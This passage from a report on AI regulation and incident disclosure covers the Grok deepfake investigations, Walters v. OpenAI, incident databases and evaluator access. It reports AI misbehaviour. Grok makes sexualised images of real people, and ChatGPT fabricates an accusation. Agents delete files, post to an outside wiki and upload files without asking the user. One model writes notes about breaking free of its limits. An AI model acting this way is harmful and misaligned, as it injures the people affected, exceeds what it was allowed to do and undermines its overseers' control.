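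| China's Article 14 | Possibly, as false and harmful information | Yes, if the service operates in mainland China |
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes | No | Yes, if the system lacked reasonable safeguards |
| Take It Down Act's removal duty | No | After someone posts it on a covered platform and the woman asks for its removal |
| California's SB 53 | No | No |

### What regulators did about Grok

In late December 2025, when Grok began editing photographs to make people appear undressed, regulators had fewer specific rules to use. The EU ban did not yet exist, and American platforms did not yet have to meet the 48-hour deadline.

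Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so the next day, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. A block takes effect quickly and doesn't require proof of what the company should have done differently, but it cuts off people who use the chatbot for other things.

The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent it, and remove it quickly when they learn of it. X announced its broader restrictions two days later. Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but continued the investigation to find out what had gone wrong.

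Nine months later the case was still open, and Ofcom had not issued even a provisional notice that X had broken the law. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that, while examining the evidence, the regulator also found that accounts whose owners had not proved their age could, in certain circumstances, still see pornography that X had placed behind an age check. X corrected this at once. On 14 October Ofcom paused that part of the case, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content.

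If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. But City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X* points out that the rules were designed for material that users post. They are unclear about pictures that the platform's own software makes.

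The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. In late January it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. X also had to send the Commission a risk assessment before adding any Grok functions that would critically affect those risks, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). In December 2025, the Commission had fined X €120 million for other breaches, including misleading blue check marks.

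The investigation had produced no decision by early December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. In one of them, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it in the reports. If platforms can decide which services to assess, they can leave out the one most likely to cause harm.

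Vergnolle also asks whether Europe needs new rules or better enforcement of those it has. The Grok case supports her concern about enforcement, since after 11 months of investigation neither Ofcom nor the Commission had issued a fine or a finding. But the new ban settles a point that the older laws left unclear by putting a duty on the company that provides the image generator, whether or not anyone posts the pictures on a platform.

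Pressure from regulators may still have sped up the repair. X first restricted the tool on 8 January, three days after Ofcom contacted it. But the public and other governments were also objecting, so the dates alone can't show which pressure mattered most.

### False statements and *Walters v. OpenAI*

A person may be able to sue for defamation when a chatbot makes a false statement about them. *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, shows that a company's warnings and efforts to reduce errors can affect the outcome.

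In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun rights group's lawsuit at a link he provided. ChatGPT responded that it could not open the link, but then produced a summary falsely stating that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the group. Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce made-up information before, and he established within about an hour and a half that the claim was false. He never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

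Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three separate reasons.

- **Meaning.** Given the warnings and what Riehl knew, a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link, and OpenAI warned users that the chatbot could be wrong.
- **Fault.** Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. The company had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about those that remained, and he had not identified a standard of care that it had failed to meet. As a public figure he also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Knowing that ChatGPT sometimes made mistakes wasn't enough.
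- **Harm.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and the judge found no basis for awarding other damages.

The warnings helped OpenAI partly because Riehl was sceptical and checked the answer. They might help less if an employer believed a similar claim and rejected a job applicant, especially one who was not a public figure and could show a loss. The ruling also comes from a state trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

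Under the judge's reasoning on fault, reviewing outputs could weaken a company's defense if it fails to correct the errors it finds. OpenAI did not know about the false claim when ChatGPT made it. If a reviewer had flagged the same claim a month earlier and the company had done nothing, Walters would have had a much stronger argument that OpenAI knew the claim was false. A complaint can have a similar effect. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025, alleging that its chatbot kept making false claims about him months after he had reported them. Meta settled, so no court decided how much the earlier notice mattered.

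The *Concord* copyright case raises the same issue, since the judge found it plausible that Anthropic's own filters had alerted it to specific infringements. Monitoring can therefore increase a company's legal risk if the company finds a particular fault and doesn't correct it. General knowledge that a model makes mistakes mattered much less in *Walters*.

A company also takes a legal risk if it avoids learning about errors. OpenAI could point to its work on reducing errors, which a company can do only if it knows about them. Under the EU ban on sexual deepfakes, failing to look for foreseeable misuse could count against a company. The safest course is usually to look for faults, act on those that reviewers confirm, and record what was done. Looking is riskier for a company that lacks the staff to act on what it finds.

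### What outsiders can learn

People outside a company mostly learn about faults from news reports, incident databases and what the company chooses to publish. The best-known databases include the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Partnership on AI supports. Rao and colleagues note that each uses its own criteria, and that specialists don't agree on what counts as an "AI incident". Totals from different databases therefore can't be compared directly.

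The OECD monitor uses software to find and classify news articles. In OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), for example, both the summary and the reason for treating the case as an incident are machine-written. The reason refers to what "the article explicitly states", so the classification depends on the accuracy of the reporting and not on an examination of the model's logs.

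News coverage can also distort how common different faults appear. Suppose chatbots gave 10,000 wrong doses in a year and made two bizarre threats. If journalists reported both threats but only one wrong dose, a database based on their reports would make threats look twice as common as wrong doses. A fault that harms thousands of people slightly, such as giving slightly high doses for the elderly, might never appear in the database.

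Companies can report faults that no journalist has noticed, but they choose which ones to report. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from the site's history. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

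Later that month, OpenAI introduced a process for tracking, investigating and publishing incidents, along with six reports of misaligned behaviour covering the previous six months. The Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny reports that OpenAI said its earlier disclosures should have been more systematic and more frequent. The company now intends to publish cases even when it has not yet explained them or is unsure what they mean.

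Some of the six cases involved models hiding information from users or making it up. The Polish news site RMF24 describes two others. In one, an unreleased research model wrote notes telling itself to break free of the roles and identities that limit other chatbots. In the other, an agent uploaded files to the internet to obtain a citation from a browser, without first asking the user. Other developers can learn what to look for from such accounts, but OpenAI decides what to disclose.

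In late 2026 some outside evaluators got more access to evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

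These evaluators can check some of a company's claims against internal evidence, which journalists and database maintainers can't do, but readers of their reports may see little of that evidence. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

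### Why companies hold back

Participants in NIST's workshops named a "lack of incentives to report incidents" as a barrier to monitoring. Rao and colleagues explain that publishing a fault can help competitors, other users and the public, but the company that reports it bears the embarrassment and legal risk. It may also look less safe than competitors that say nothing. One workshop participant said that companies have no incentive to build monitoring unless customers will pay for it.

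Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold details. An incident report may contain a conversation that identifies a patient even without naming them. Details of a model or its safeguards may be trade secrets, or could help someone repeat an attack. But companies can also use these reasons as an excuse, and outsiders who can't see the evidence can't easily tell when they do.

One compromise is for developers to report in confidence to an authority that can compare cases from several companies. California exempts incident reports under SB 53 from its public records law, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. A developer can report a dangerous failure without giving the details to its competitors. The public will learn what kinds of incident occurred, but a hospital choosing a chatbot won't be able to tell from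 the summary which developers reported them.
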